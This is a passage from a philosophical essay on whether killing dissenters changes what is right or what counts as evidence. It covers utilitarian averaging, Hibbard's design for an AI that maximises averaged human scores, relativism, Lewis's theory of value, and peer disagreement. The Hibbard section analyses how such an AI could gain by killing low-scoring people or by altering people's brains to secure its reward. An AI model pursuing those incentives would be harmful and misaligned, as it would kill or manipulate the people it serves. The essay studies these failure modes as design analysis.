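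- They can say that people get better results by following firm rules than by calculating. But this leaves the killing right whenever it would in fact have the best results.

Knutsson also thinks killing to prevent suffering is easier to defend than killing to produce extra happiness. That is plausible if the suffering is severe. It is much less plausible in another case he describes, a paradise whose inhabitants would suffer only mildly and briefly. Negative utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right there too.

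In *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that a utilitarian could spare the people alive today and lose almost no value. If future civilisations could fill billions of galaxies, the participant argues, it would be absurd not to leave one to existing beings. Someone replies with the example of a totalitarian leader who rules the Earth and has the technology to kill and replace people. The reply has some force, because a strict maximiser would kill for any gain in the total, however small. The first participant is recommending a compromise between maximising and leaving people alone.

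### An average over a fixed list of people

Averaging over a fixed list of people solves both problems, because nobody leaves the list by dying and no replacement can join it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014) uses such a list in a mathematical design for an AI that acts on human values.

The design has two stages. The first-stage AI only observes people and learns a model of the world, which includes a simulated version of each person. The second-stage AI acts. To judge a possible future, it asks each simulated person to score that future from 0 to 1, with parents or guardians answering for young children, and takes the average. If *D* is the list of people, |*D*| is their number, and *u*<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*) is the score that person *d* gives to future *z*, the AI tries to maximise

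*U*(*z*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *u*<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*).

Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to the principle of one person, one vote, since nobody can gain influence by claiming to care a million times more than others. He adds three safeguards to stop the AI from raising the average by changing the people.

The first safeguard is to have the AI judge futures by people's present values. If it used the scores that people would give in the future, it could raise those scores by altering the people. Hibbard gives the example of an AI that performs brain surgery on a man so that it gets its reward whether or not it helps him. In Hibbard's design, the AI shows the future to a simulation of the person as he is now, lets the simulation explore it, and records the score it gives. Making people easier to please later would therefore not raise the score.

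The second safeguard is the list, which contains only the people alive when the AI starts to act. If newcomers counted, the AI could raise the average by creating people whose wishes were easy to satisfy. The list also prevents the kind of replacement Knutsson describes, because a new being's happiness adds nothing to the average unless someone on the list cares about it.

As a third safeguard, Hibbard keeps dead people on the list with a score of zero. Hibbard warns that if the AI simply dropped them, it might cause the deaths of people with low scores. Suppose three people score a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.60. If the third person dies and is dropped from the list, the average rises to 0.85. If he stays on the list with a score of zero, the average falls to 0.57.

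The score of zero applies only to people who are dead at the time from which the AI takes people's values. If it uses the values people had when it started, everyone on the list was alive then, so a future victim gives his own score to the future in which he dies. Most people would presumably score such a future very low, but someone willing to die for a cause might not. The zero matters when the AI uses values from a later time, and Hibbard wants it to keep its picture of human values up to date.

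Hibbard also considers removing people from the average only after they have died, just before the AI plans its next action. The AI would then have no reason to kill them, because its plans would not account for the removal. But its formula would keep changing in a way that its planning ignored, which he regards as inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Giving the dead a score of zero avoids this inconsistency.

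### What the zero doesn't prevent

Because the list's length is fixed, maximising the average score is the same as maximising the sum. The AI therefore has a reason to kill someone whenever the survivors' scores would rise by more than the victim's score. If the third person's death raises the other two scores by 0.06 each, the average becomes (0.96 + 0.86 + 0)/3 = 0.607, which is again higher than if he had lived.

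The least satisfied people are the easiest to sacrifice, because the AI has the least to make up for. In a village of 100, killing someone who scores 0.1 raises the average if each of the other 99 gains just over 0.001. Someone who would score every possible future at zero has no protection. Zero is the lowest possible score, so the penalty for a death can't be made stricter without changing the scale.

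Hibbard considers having the AI maximise the lowest score instead, because John Rawls argued that economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The AI would then concentrate on the third person, whose 0.1 is the lowest score. But the rule has no good way to treat him once he is dead, as the three options in the table show.

| Treatment of the third person after death | Average score (0.60 before) | Lowest score (0.10 before) |
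|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the list | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Kept at his last score | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Scored zero | 0.57 | 0.00 |

If an AI that maximizes the lowest satisfaction score stops counting people when they die, killing a man who scores 0.1 when everyone else scores at least 0.8 raises the lowest score to at least 0.8. If it scores the dead as zero, it has a reason to keep him alive, but once anyone it counts has died, even of old age, the lowest score is zero whatever the AI does, so it has no reason to help anyone or to avoid killing anyone else. If it keeps his last score, killing him doesn't reduce the lowest score, which can then never rise above 0.1. A living person whom nothing could satisfy would cause a similar problem. Hibbard also thinks the rule is politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies don't help only their worst-off members.

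He settles on a compromise, in which the AI transforms each score before taking the average:

*U*(*z*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *f*(*u*<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*)).

The function *f* is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly, so raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation. Unlike the lowest-score rule, *f* still gives the AI reason to help everyone else after somebody has died.

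It also makes killing dissatisfied people less attractive. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular function, but *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2 meets his conditions. With this function, the three people's average is 0.657 before the killing. If the survivors gain 0.06 each, the killing now lowers the average to 0.633. It would raise the average only if they gained much more, for instance if their scores rose to 1 and 0.95.

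A curved function helps less in a large population. If the other 99 villagers all score 0.9, each would have to gain about 0.0024 instead of 0.001 before killing someone who scores 0.1 became worthwhile. A more sharply curved function would raise the required gain further, but the AI could still reach it by spreading small benefits over enough people. Hibbard relies on people giving low scores to terrible futures, which would include many futures with killings. That protects victims only if enough other people care about what happens to them.

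### Happiness and ethical views

The scores in Hibbard's design are people's own judgements of possible futures. He says they may reflect either self-interest or concern for others, so someone can give a low score without being miserable. A rich and healthy woman might give a future 0.1 because she thinks its treatment of animals is monstrous. An AI that dropped the dead from its average would have as much reason to kill her as to kill someone in constant pain. Keeping a fixed list of people and scoring the dead as zero therefore gives some protection to dissenters as well as to the unhappy.

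But happiness matters for the sake of the people who have it, so killing an unhappy person defeats the purpose of making people happy. The whole-life average expresses this idea mathematically. People combine ethical views for other reasons. As in the poisoned village, higher average approval after the woman's death is no evidence that the treatment of animals is acceptable.

The whole-life average is also a poor model for combining ethical views. Past happiness enters the average as a fixed amount. If past people's ethical views counted equally with living people's, the dead could outvote everyone alive. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at around 100 billion, of whom about 7 billion are alive, so the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one.

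Scoring the dead as zero also works differently for ethical views than for happiness. A dead person gets no more happiness, so it makes sense to add none. But an ethical view ranks possible futures, and giving every future a zero doesn't rank them. Suppose the AI has to choose between two plans, and the third person strongly prefers plan B. If that person is dead and both plans get a zero on their behalf, the scores no longer reflect that preference.

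| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second person | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third person | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average with all three alive | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Average with the third person dead and scored zero | 0.57 | 0.37 |

With all three alive, the AI chooses plan B. If a supporter of plan A murders the third person and the AI then updates its values, it chooses plan A, as it would if it had dropped him from the list. Hibbard points out that someone who gives every future the same score doesn't affect what the AI does. The zero can discourage the AI from killing the third person, but it doesn't discourage anyone else from killing him to change the AI's choice.

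If the AI kept using the values it read before the murder, the third person's 0.9 would still count and plan B would win. But Hibbard rejects permanently fixed values because he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems went on serving our old values after we had changed. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky would not let Americans of 1800 judge the America of 2000. The AI could update the living people's scores and keep the last scores of murder victims, but its designers would then have to decide how long a dead person's views should count. As with the Carthaginians, that depends on whether the dead have claims of their own.

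## Killing the dissenters when a society's beliefs decide what is right

An AI can act on people's average score without anyone assuming that a high average makes an act right. But some philosophers hold that acts are right or wrong because of what a group accepts or would value. On such a view, someone who kills part of the group may change which acts are right, as well as what a machine or a government does.

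### The objection to cultural relativism

Cultural relativists think that right and wrong depend on a society's moral code. Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, list five claims that relativists have made and treat as central the claim that a society's norms determine what is right within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a broader definition, on which moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group.

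The objection from killing dissenters is easiest to see if "right" means "most members of this society accept it". Suppose a regime sends debtors to work in its mines. Of the society's 1,000 members, 450 accept this practice and 550 object, so it is wrong. The regime then shoots 101 of the objectors. The survivors accept the practice by 450 to 449, so it is now right, though most of them may still condemn the shootings, as the surviving villagers condemned the poisoning.

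The regime has given nobody a reason to view forced labour more favourably. The debtors still work in the same mines under the same conditions. If the practice was wrong because of what it did to them, it should still be wrong.

Rachels and Rachels make a related complaint about the Chinese troops who killed hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of peaceful protesters in the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. They argue that relativism would prevent us from saying that China's policies of oppression are wrong. Their complaint is about a society whose code already permits repression, whereas the regime with the mines is at first condemned under its society's code and escapes that condemnation by killing people.

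A relativist can't easily say that the society has become worse, either. Rachels and Rachels point out that she can't call women's emancipation real progress, because the old society conformed to its own standards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, the standpoint that makes a moral judgement true may be that of a culture or a historical period, and no standpoint is privileged over the others. If the society before the shootings and the society after them are two such standpoints, the change is a disaster from the first and an improvement from the second, and the relativist can't say which view is correct.

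### The reformer's problem

The same definition makes every lone critic wrong. If "right" means what most people accept, the first person in a slave-owning society to call slavery wrong says something false, however good her reasons. Her claim stays false until more than half the society agrees with her, so everyone she persuades before then comes to believe something false. If she accepts the definition herself, she knows that she is persuading them of a falsehood.

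Suppose a moral claim is right when most of a society accepts it, and a reformer has 450 supporters out of 1,000 people. She can make her claim true by converting 51 opponents or by killing 101, and the definition treats both as equally good ways of becoming right. It can't explain why most people think a reformer who persuades others has discovered or shown them something, while one who shoots them has not.

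Rachels and Rachels say a relativist can accept reform that brings a society closer to its own ideals, but not reform that challenges those ideals. Ending American slavery may have been reform of the first kind, since opponents of slavery before the Civil War could appeal to values that people already held. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't obvious that all moral progress has been of this kind.

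### Three replies

A relativist can answer that a moral code is a practice that people teach to their children and use to settle disputes, and that it needn't change whenever majority opinion does. The Stanford article distinguishes what people think their code requires from what its fundamental standards imply, so a whole society can be mistaken about its own code. A critic who says the mines break the society's rule against slavery may then be right even if everyone else disagrees, and shooting her doesn't change what the rule implies.

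The regime also has to deal with the rule against murder. Rachels and Rachels argue that every society needs such a rule, because people who might be killed at any moment would avoid each other and large-scale society would be impossible. But they add that societies may recognise different exceptions to their rules. The regime can keep the rule and make an exception for enemies of the state.

Treating a society's code as a practice helps the reformer but only delays a regime that kills to change the code, because a practice lasts only as long as people keep it up. If the regime kills the judges and teachers who uphold the old standards and raises the next generation on its own standards, the code will eventually change. This might take fewer deaths than changing the result of a poll, since killing thirty well-chosen people could affect a code more than killing 101 ordinary objectors. A critic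 who rejects the code's fundamental standards is also still wrong by definition.

The relativist might say instead that a society's standards are those its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. Killing people who object out of ignorance would then not change the standards, though killing reasonable and well-informed objectors still might. The Stanford article raises the question of why only members should count, when there are reasonable and well-informed people elsewhere. Counting all of them would make it almost impossible for the regime to change the standards by killing people, but it would also give up most of what makes the view relativist.

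The philosopher Gilbert Harman ties some moral judgements to implicit agreements between people. But a powerful minority can dictate an agreement, and it may be prudent for the weak to accept terms that have no genuine authority over them. A very clear example is when survivors accept terms from people who have just shot their neighbours.

Another reply is that the norms of the victims' society are the ones that apply. Rachels and Rachels consider the German invasion of Poland in 1939, which a relativist seemingly can't criticise if it conformed to Nazi ideals. They answer on the relativist's behalf that a culture's norms apply within its own bounds, so German soldiers who entered Poland were subject to Polish norms, which obviously prohibited slaughtering innocent Poles.

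This works against invaders, at least until they have replaced the population and its culture. It doesn't help dissenters at home, who belong to the same society as their killers. The relativist could treat the dissenters as a society of their own, because people belong to religions and ethnic groups as well as countries, and there is no objective way to tell which group counts. But the regime's supporters could then claim to be a society too, with norms that permit the shootings. And if location decided which society's norms apply, the regime could make it permissible to kill a foreign critic by first bringing her across the border.

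The most effective reply is that a critic may judge by her own society's code. Appraiser relativists apply the standards of whoever makes the judgement, while agent relativists apply the standards of the people being judged. The Stanford article describes appraiser relativism as the more common view. An appraiser relativist abroad can call the shootings wrong because her own society's code condemns them, and the regime can't change that code by killing its own citizens. She can also condemn the killings at Tiananmen this way, which makes that complaint much stronger against agent relativists.

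But when a supporter of the regime calls the shootings right, he is correct by his own code. On some versions of relativism, he and the foreign critic don't disagree, just as two people in different places don't disagree when one says the sun is shining and the other says it isn't. The reply also does little for a survivor under the regime who privately thinks the shootings were wrong, because she is mistaken once her society's code permits them. If she judges by her own values instead of her society's, no number of deaths can make her wrong, but then neither she nor anyone else can appeal to a standard the whole society shares. Many relativists regard having such a standard as the main advantage of their view.

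So the appeal to the critic's own code still works, but only for people outside the society. The appeal to the victims' society still works when the victims are foreign. If the appeal to practice is correct, the killer's work takes longer but is still possible.

### Limits that no society can change

Some philosophers let societies decide what is right only within limits. David Copp holds that a society's moral code is justified only if rationality would require the society to choose it. That choice depends partly on the society's values, but more on needs that Copp thinks all societies share, such as maintaining their population and their system of cooperation from one generation to the next. Any justified code would have to promote people's physical survival. The shootings wouldn't become right if a majority accepted them, because acceptance doesn't justify a code.

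David Wong argues that any adequate morality includes "accommodation", a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relationships with people we disagree with, which rules out killing them. Philippa Foot says the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was objectively wrong, though she allows that some other moral judgements may be true by one society's standards and false by another's.

Under these limits, the killing is wrong, but it may still change some of what is right afterwards. In Wong's theory, several moralities can be true, and they may give different priorities to individual rights and social utility. Within the limits, a society's culture determines which morality applies there. Suppose a regime kills the people who put individual rights first. It has acted wrongly, but the surviving culture may now put social utility first, and that priority is then correct for the survivors. Wong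 could require that a culture reach its priorities without killing, but few existing cultures would clearly meet that requirement.

### Lewis's theory of value

Other theories define value by how people would respond to things, instead of by a society's code. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form of such an account, for an attribute *P* such as redness or wrongness:

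*x* is *P* if and only if every being of sort *B* would respond in manner *R* if presented with *x* under conditions *C*.

For redness, *B* might be people with normal eyesight, *C* daylight and *R* a certain visual experience. For wrongness, *R* might be disapproval. A killer can change *B* if it covers only the present members of a society, but not if it covers every possible human being. Because the formula requires everyone in *B* to respond alike, one death may be enough to change whether something is *P*. Suppose that *P* is goodness, *R* is approval, and 999 members of a society would approve of the mines while one woman would not. Under the formula, the mines aren't good while she is alive, but they become good if somebody kills her.

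In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith explains the appeal of theories of this kind. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to motivate people, and motivation requires desire. If judging something valuable means believing that we would be disposed to favour it under suitable conditions, a moral judgement can be a belief and still be closely connected with desire.

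*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) defines a value as anything of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to be wanting to want it, and he thinks conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. The theory is subjective because it explains value by our attitudes, but it doesn't make every opinion about value true. People may fail to value something because they have never properly imagined it. So, as with coherent extrapolated volition, the regime gains nothing by killing people whose objections wouldn't survive better understanding.

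Lewis says his definition raises the question of who "we" are. If "we" are all of humanity, the regime would have to kill people far beyond its borders. If "we" are the members of one society, killing dissenters at home can make the mines good. If "we" are the speaker and people with similar dispositions, a supporter's "we" never included the dissenters, so he doesn't need to kill them to make the mines good in his sense. But then, before anyone died, his claim that the mines were good and the dissenters' claim that they were bad could both have been true.

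Nolan (2021) says in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, what a person can correctly call good or right depends, roughly, on that person's attitudes. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan also points out that Lewis didn't think we should always produce as much value as possible. He took duties, rights and loyalties seriously, so someone with his ethical views could condemn the shootings even if the mines had become good. This defence works only while people still have the attitudes those duties depend on.

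### Rigidification

Lewis also asks what would have been valuable if we had been disposed differently. On a simple reading of his definition, if everyone had been disposed to value cruelty, cruelty would have been good. Some philosophers avoid this result by rigidification. They define a value term by the responses of the actual present population, so later changes in people do not change what the term refers to.

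Suppose a town uses "pace" to mean the length of the mayor's stride. If the townspeople mean the stride of whoever is mayor at the time, a pace gets longer when they elect a mayor with a longer stride. If they mean the stride of the woman who is mayor today, a pace stays the same length whoever succeeds her.

Someone who fears the regime can use "good" and "bad" in this second way.

1. Before the shootings, she ties the words to the dispositions of the 1,000 people now alive. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that the majority's dispositions decide.
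2. Under ideal conditions, 550 of them would still be disposed against the mines, so the mines are bad.
3. She imagines a future in which the regime has shot 101 of the 550.
4. She judges the mines in that future by the dispositions of the original 1,000, ignoring what the 899 survivors would prefer. The mines are still bad.

The regime can therefore change who is alive to respond, but it can't make the mines good in her sense of the word. Her definition has to fix a time as well as the actual world. Tying "good" only to actual people would exclude imaginary people who love cruelty, but the killings could still change what counts as good, because the survivors are actual people too.

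Lewis suspected that rigidification makes the problem harder to express without removing it. He writes that his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that "it comes too close for comfort". If we had been disposed to value cruelty, we could have tied the word "value" to our own actual dispositions in the same way, and we would then have spoken truly in calling cruelty a value. A speaker who has rigidified the word can't say that cruelty would have been good, but she can still say that people following her rule would have been correct to call it good, which is hardly more comforting.

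Killing the dissenters produces people who can do exactly this. The survivors can rigidify on themselves.

| Speaker | Whose dispositions fix "good" and "bad" | True description of the mines |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone before the shootings | The original 1,000 | Bad |
| A survivor who keeps the old meaning | The original 1,000 | Bad |
| A survivor who rigidifies on the present | The 899 survivors | Good |

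A survivor who rigidifies on the present ties "good" to the people alive when he speaks. He doesn't contradict the dead, because he means something different by the word. A defender of the old meaning might object that the survivor has changed the subject, but the survivor can answer that the dead also tied the word to the people alive when they spoke.

Lewis wants a conceptual connection between value and motivation, which makes it harder to argue that the survivors should keep the old meaning of "good". A town can keep its old pace as a unit of length because it needs the unit to be stable. But if value is supposed to motivate people, the survivors are motivated by their own dispositions, not by those of the people they shot. The victims could truly say that shooting them wouldn't make the mines good, but Lewis's theory gives the survivors no reason to go on using the word as the victims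 did.

Lewis defends his theory by denying that values can differ from what we are disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his challenge to critics to tell a detailed story in which something specific is a value but we aren't disposed to value it, or in which we are disposed to value something that isn't a value. The mines suggest such a story. A survivor wonders whether they are really good or whether her side has merely shot the people who would have opposed them. Lewis could reply that she is asking whether the survivors would still favour the mines after imagining them more fully. But she might be certain that they would and still wonder whether the mines are good.

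Svavarsdóttir's own example is a person who cares a lot about clean and neat surroundings but doubts that having them is of great value. She concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though someone could still propose it as a reform of the concept. Anyone who expected to be among the 101 would have good reason to oppose that reform.

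### Moral realism

Moral realists think that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone believes or would value. Rachels and Rachels compare ethics with geography. People in some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but their disagreement with us doesn't show that there is no fact about its shape. If a regime shot everyone who thinks that the earth is round, the survivors would all agree that it is flat, and they would be wrong. In the same way, the shootings reduce the number of people who object to the mines without changing whether the objectors were right. A lone critic of slavery can also be right before anyone else agrees.

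On a realist view, killing can still affect what people ought to do next. A consequentialist might think polygamy is right in one society and wrong in another because its consequences differ, and a massacre changes the consequences of many acts. But the deaths matter here through their effects on people's lives, and killing someone for her opinion doesn't make the opposite opinion any truer.

Rachels and Rachels use a similar contrast to argue against relativism. They say that we all want to condemn slavery wherever it occurs, and that relativism can't be correct because it conflicts with this judgement. A relativist can object that this assumes what she denies, that slavery is wrong independently of any code. The Stanford article suggests a better version, that we may have more reason to trust such judgements than any argument for relativism. The case of the mines supports this version,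 because it is hard to be as sure of any theory of what "right" means as we are that shooting 101 critics of forced labour does nothing to justify it.

That is a strong argument against the view that majority acceptance makes acts right, but a much weaker one for realism. Appraiser relativists abroad can condemn the shootings too, and so can people who think moral judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Realists also have to explain how people discover moral truths, and why thoughtful people still disagree about fundamental questions. They usually blame factual mistakes, prejudice or self-interest, but it is difficult to show that these caused any particular disagreement.

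Moral realism, even if true, would not protect anyone from the regime either. The mines would still be wrong after the shootings, but a child born afterwards might never meet anyone who thought so.

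## A tyrant kills the dissenters: agreement among survivors as evidence

Suppose the regime then shoots everyone who objects to the mines. A child who grows up afterwards may notice that every adult she meets accepts the mines, and conclude that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. This is a respectable way to reason even if moral realism is true, and the wise crowd reason for following an aggregate view relies on it, but these adults agree because the regime shot the people who didn't.

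### Kelly's tyrant

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, discusses disagreement between epistemic peers, people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. Many philosophers accept conciliationism, the position that you should become less confident in a view when you find that a peer rejects it. Kelly argues against this position, partly with a brief example in which "an evil and intolerant tyrant" has put to death the many people who would have disagreed about some question.

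1. Suppose that peers who disagree with us give us a reason to doubt our view, but that only actual disagreement can do this.
2. A tyrant kills everyone who disagrees or would have come to disagree.
3. Nobody now disagrees, so the reason for doubt has gone and we can be confident again.
4. But the killings have nothing to do with whether our view is true, so they can't justify more confidence.
5. So either merely possible disagreement also gives us a reason for doubt, or actual disagreement matters less than we supposed.

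If every possible disagreement counted, we would have to doubt almost everything, because somebody could have disagreed with almost any belief. Kelly points out that we needn't worry that an insane person might disagree with us. A possible dissenter should trouble us only if there are good reasons for the dissent, and we find that out by examining the reasons. But good reasons would justify doubt whether or not anybody accepted them, so Kelly concludes that disagreement, actual or possible, is "superfluous" to the case for doubt.

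Kelly adds an example about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a player chooses whether to take one box or two after a predictor has filled them based on its forecast of her choice. Philosophers disagree about the right choice. Kelly imagines a world in which everyone who studies the puzzle happens to favour one box. He doubts that students in that world and ours should reach different conclusions, since they have the same arguments.

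A conciliationist can reject step 3. The reason for doubt was that many able people had considered the question and reached a different answer, and killing them doesn't change that. Similarly, someone who has read a thermometer still has that evidence after it is smashed. This reply works if the victims had already made up their minds. If the tyrant killed them before they had thought about the question, they never reached a different answer that could count as evidence.

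Kelly also worries about counting the same evidence twice. An insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how one teenager drove, her age would no longer matter. Similarly, if I have already considered all your evidence, perhaps your opinion adds nothing. But I may have misjudged the evidence. When two people add up the same bill and get different totals, each has good reason to check the sum, even though both have seen the same figures.

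Kelly himself says the worry about double-counting isn't decisive, and he accepts that a reasonable person's opinion is evidence about what the shared evidence supports. In the later *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) holds that the right response to a disagreement depends on all the evidence, including the opinions. On that view the victims' opinions can have some weight as evidence, though perhaps less than conciliationists think.

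### Coins that a tyrant destroys

In *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, Barnett and Li defend conciliationism in the harder case, where the tyrant kills people before they have formed a view. Their tyrant foresees what everyone will believe. He executes the 1,000 people who would have believed a certain claim, and the 1,000 he spares all come to reject it. Barnett and Li think survivors who know what he did should suspend judgement. But they don't think you should suspend judgement whenever you realise a peer could have disagreed with you, so they have to explain why the tyrant's case is different.

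A warehouse full of coins illustrates the problem. Each coin has a claim on one side and its denial on the other, and is more likely to land with the true side up. You can flip each coin only once, so you learn more by flipping more coins. A tyrant vaporises any coin that is about to land on the denial, so you see only coins that land on the claim. It would be foolish to ignore the coins he destroyed, and just as foolish to doubt the claim merely because a coin you haven't flipped might land on the denial.

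Barnett and Li say the difference lies in how you collect the results. Suppose a friend searches the warehouse for coins that landed on the denial and brings you a list of a hundred. All of them are real, but the warehouse is so large that she could have made this list whichever side was true. A good method must pick out results on each side at about the same rate as the coins produce them when nobody interferes.

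The same rule applies to opinions. When you imagine a peer who disagrees with you, you choose that opinion because it dissents. The tyrant's survivors are also a selected group, because he killed the dissenters. Counting his victims as well corrects the selection and leaves 1,000 people on each side.

This reply gives up the idea that actual disagreement always matters more than possible disagreement, so it concedes part of Kelly's point. Some actual disagreement doesn't matter at all. Suppose a million people answer a question on a maths test, and each has a 90 per cent chance of getting it right. About 100,000 will get it wrong, so a teacher can easily find 100 who disagree with you even if you are right.

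Barnett and Li don't discuss the Newcomb example, but their rule suggests an answer. If everyone in Kelly's imagined world judged the puzzle independently, their agreement is evidence for taking one box. The student there shouldn't give up that view just because she can imagine our divided world, since she can equally well imagine a world where everyone takes both boxes.

Barnett and Li say that merely possible disagreement rarely matters in real life. Tyrants who can foresee beliefs are certainly rare, but regimes do kill people for opinions they already hold. Anyone who later surveys only the survivors makes the same mistake as someone who counts only the surviving coins.

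Conciliationism remains controversial. Dixon (2024) argues in *No hope for conciliationism* that it undermines itself, since its supporters have peers who reject it. Justin (2025) defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*. The victims' opinions can matter even if conciliationism is false, as long as an able person's judgement is some evidence of the truth.

### A hundred judges

Suppose 100 judges decide whether A or B is the right answer to a moral question. They judge independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever answer is correct. Forty favour A and 60 favour B.

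A vote for B is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if B is correct as if A is correct. A vote for A is 1.5 times as likely if A is correct. The 40 votes for A cancel 40 of the votes for B, which leaves 20. The votes therefore favour B by

1.5<sup>20</sup> ≈ 3,300 to 1.

If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, these are the odds that B is correct. Otherwise, we multiply them by the earlier odds.

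A tyrant now kills all 60 supporters of B. Someone who thinks the 40 survivors were the only judges will calculate that their votes favour A by

1.5<sup>40</sup> ≈ 11 million to 1.

But someone who knows that the tyrant killed 60 people for favouring B should still think the evidence favours B by 3,300 to 1, because nobody has learned anything new about the moral question. The tyrant can't take reassurance from the survivors' agreement either, because he knows how he produced it.

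An observer needs to know both how the tyrant chose his victims and how many he killed. If she thinks an epidemic killed 60 judges at random, she will still calculate odds of 11 million to 1 in favor of A. If she knows that the tyrant killed every supporter of B but has no idea how many there were, the survivors' agreement is almost no evidence for A, just as the poisoner's majority was no evidence about eating animals.

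The number of victims matters because persecution doesn't show that the victims were right. If the tyrant had killed ten supporters of B and spared 90 supporters of A, all 100 votes together would favour A by 1.5<sup>80</sup> to 1, or about 120 trillion to 1. Someone who sided with the victims out of sympathy would then probably be wrong about the moral question, though right to condemn the killings.

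Random killings also destroy evidence, but they don't usually reverse it. If the tyrant had killed 60 of the original 100 judges at random, about 16 supporters of A and 24 supporters of B would remain. Their votes would favour B by 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 26 to 1.

All this assumes the tyrant would have killed B's supporters whether or not B was correct. If he persecutes only views he has good reason to fear are true, his choice of victims is further evidence for B.

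### Opinions that people copy from each other

The assumption that the judges are independent is doubtful in ethics, because people learn many of their moral views from their families, schools and religions. Suppose the 100 judges belong to ten groups of ten, and in each group one person thought about the question and the other nine copied the answer. Then there are only four independent judgements for A and six for B.

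| What the observer knows | 100 independent judges | Ten groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 opinions | 3,300 to 1 for B | 2.25 to 1 for B |
| Only the 40 survivors' opinions | 11 million to 1 for A | 5 to 1 for A |
| The survivors' opinions, and that the tyrant killed an unknown number of B's supporters | About even | About even |
| The survivors' opinions, and that the tyrant killed 60 supporters of B | 3,300 to 1 for B | 2.25 to 1 for B |

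When people copy their ethical views from others, killing dissenters destroys less evidence and misleads people less. Copying also means that a large population can add very little evidence. If the 40 survivors have 4,000 descendants who all accept A because their parents taught it to them, the descendants' agreement is no better evidence than the survivors' was.

Barnett and Li reply that people are usually at least partly independent, and that partly independent opinions are still useful. They imagine coins that tend to land the same way as the coin before. The first coin is right 75 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 85.5 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 91 per cent. But the later coins are also more accurate than the first. The third coin alone is right almost 85 per cent of the time, so using a majority of three instead improves accuracy by less than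 one percentage point.

The figure of 60 per cent is also hard to justify, because nobody has an answer key for moral judgements. Suppose people are right only 40 per cent of the time about a practice that makes them rich. The 60 votes for B are then evidence for A. Barnett and Li argue that anyone who trusts her own judgement must think her peers are right more often than not, since they are as reliable as she is. Their argument gives her a reason to be consistent, but it doesn't show that she or her peers are reliable.

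### When nobody knows about the killings

If the child has never heard of the shootings, she isn't to blame for treating the adults' agreement as evidence. But if she thinks they are independent judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, their agreement ought to surprise her. Forty such judges would all reach the correct answer only about once in 750 million cases.

Even a slight suspicion that somebody removed every opponent of A therefore greatly weakens the evidence. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of this, the odds in favour of A fall from 11 million to 1 to about even, because removal would explain the agreement so much better than luck.

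The agreement could also have an innocent explanation. The adults may have copied their views from each other, or they may be much better judges than she assumed. If each were right 95 per cent of the time, all 40 would reach the correct answer about once in eight cases. She might conclude that they are excellent judges of morality and start to trust them on other questions. The killings would then have misled her about the adults' reliability as well as about the mines, because she can't see that opinion was once split 40 to 60. To tell which explanation is correct, she needs to know the society's history, which the regime has strong reason to hide.

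### Arguments that nobody lived to make

So far, each victim has counted only as a vote, but the victims might also have produced new arguments. Even Kelly thinks actual dissenters are useful in this way. People often fail to notice how strong the case for a view is until somebody defends it, and a variety of opinions may lead to better evidence later. So the tyrant does epistemic damage even if the number of people who hold a view doesn't matter in itself.

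Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) that thinking about the philosophers we could have had can lead us to give up some of our philosophical beliefs. Pigliucci describes Ballantyne's talk on the idea in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (2012). Some people who would have made good philosophers chose other careers, and some philosophers died young. If they had examined our best arguments, they would very probably have given us reasons to abandon some of our conclusions.

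Fantl (2020), in a review of Ballantyne's later book *Knowing Our Limits*, isn't reassured by the possible reply that other missing philosophers would have answered these objections. He explains that we would then have possible objections and possible answers, and we wouldn't know which were correct.

Pigliucci asks what we should do about this, since we can't consult people who don't exist. He reports that Ballantyne seemed to want more humility without complete scepticism, which leaves open how much less confident we should be in any particular belief. Fantl adds that we can sometimes reject an objection even when we can't say what is wrong with it. Someone who sees a clever "proof" that 2 = 1 can be sure that it contains a mistake before she finds it. Similarly, she may be more confident that forced labour is wrong than that any missing philosopher could have shown otherwise.

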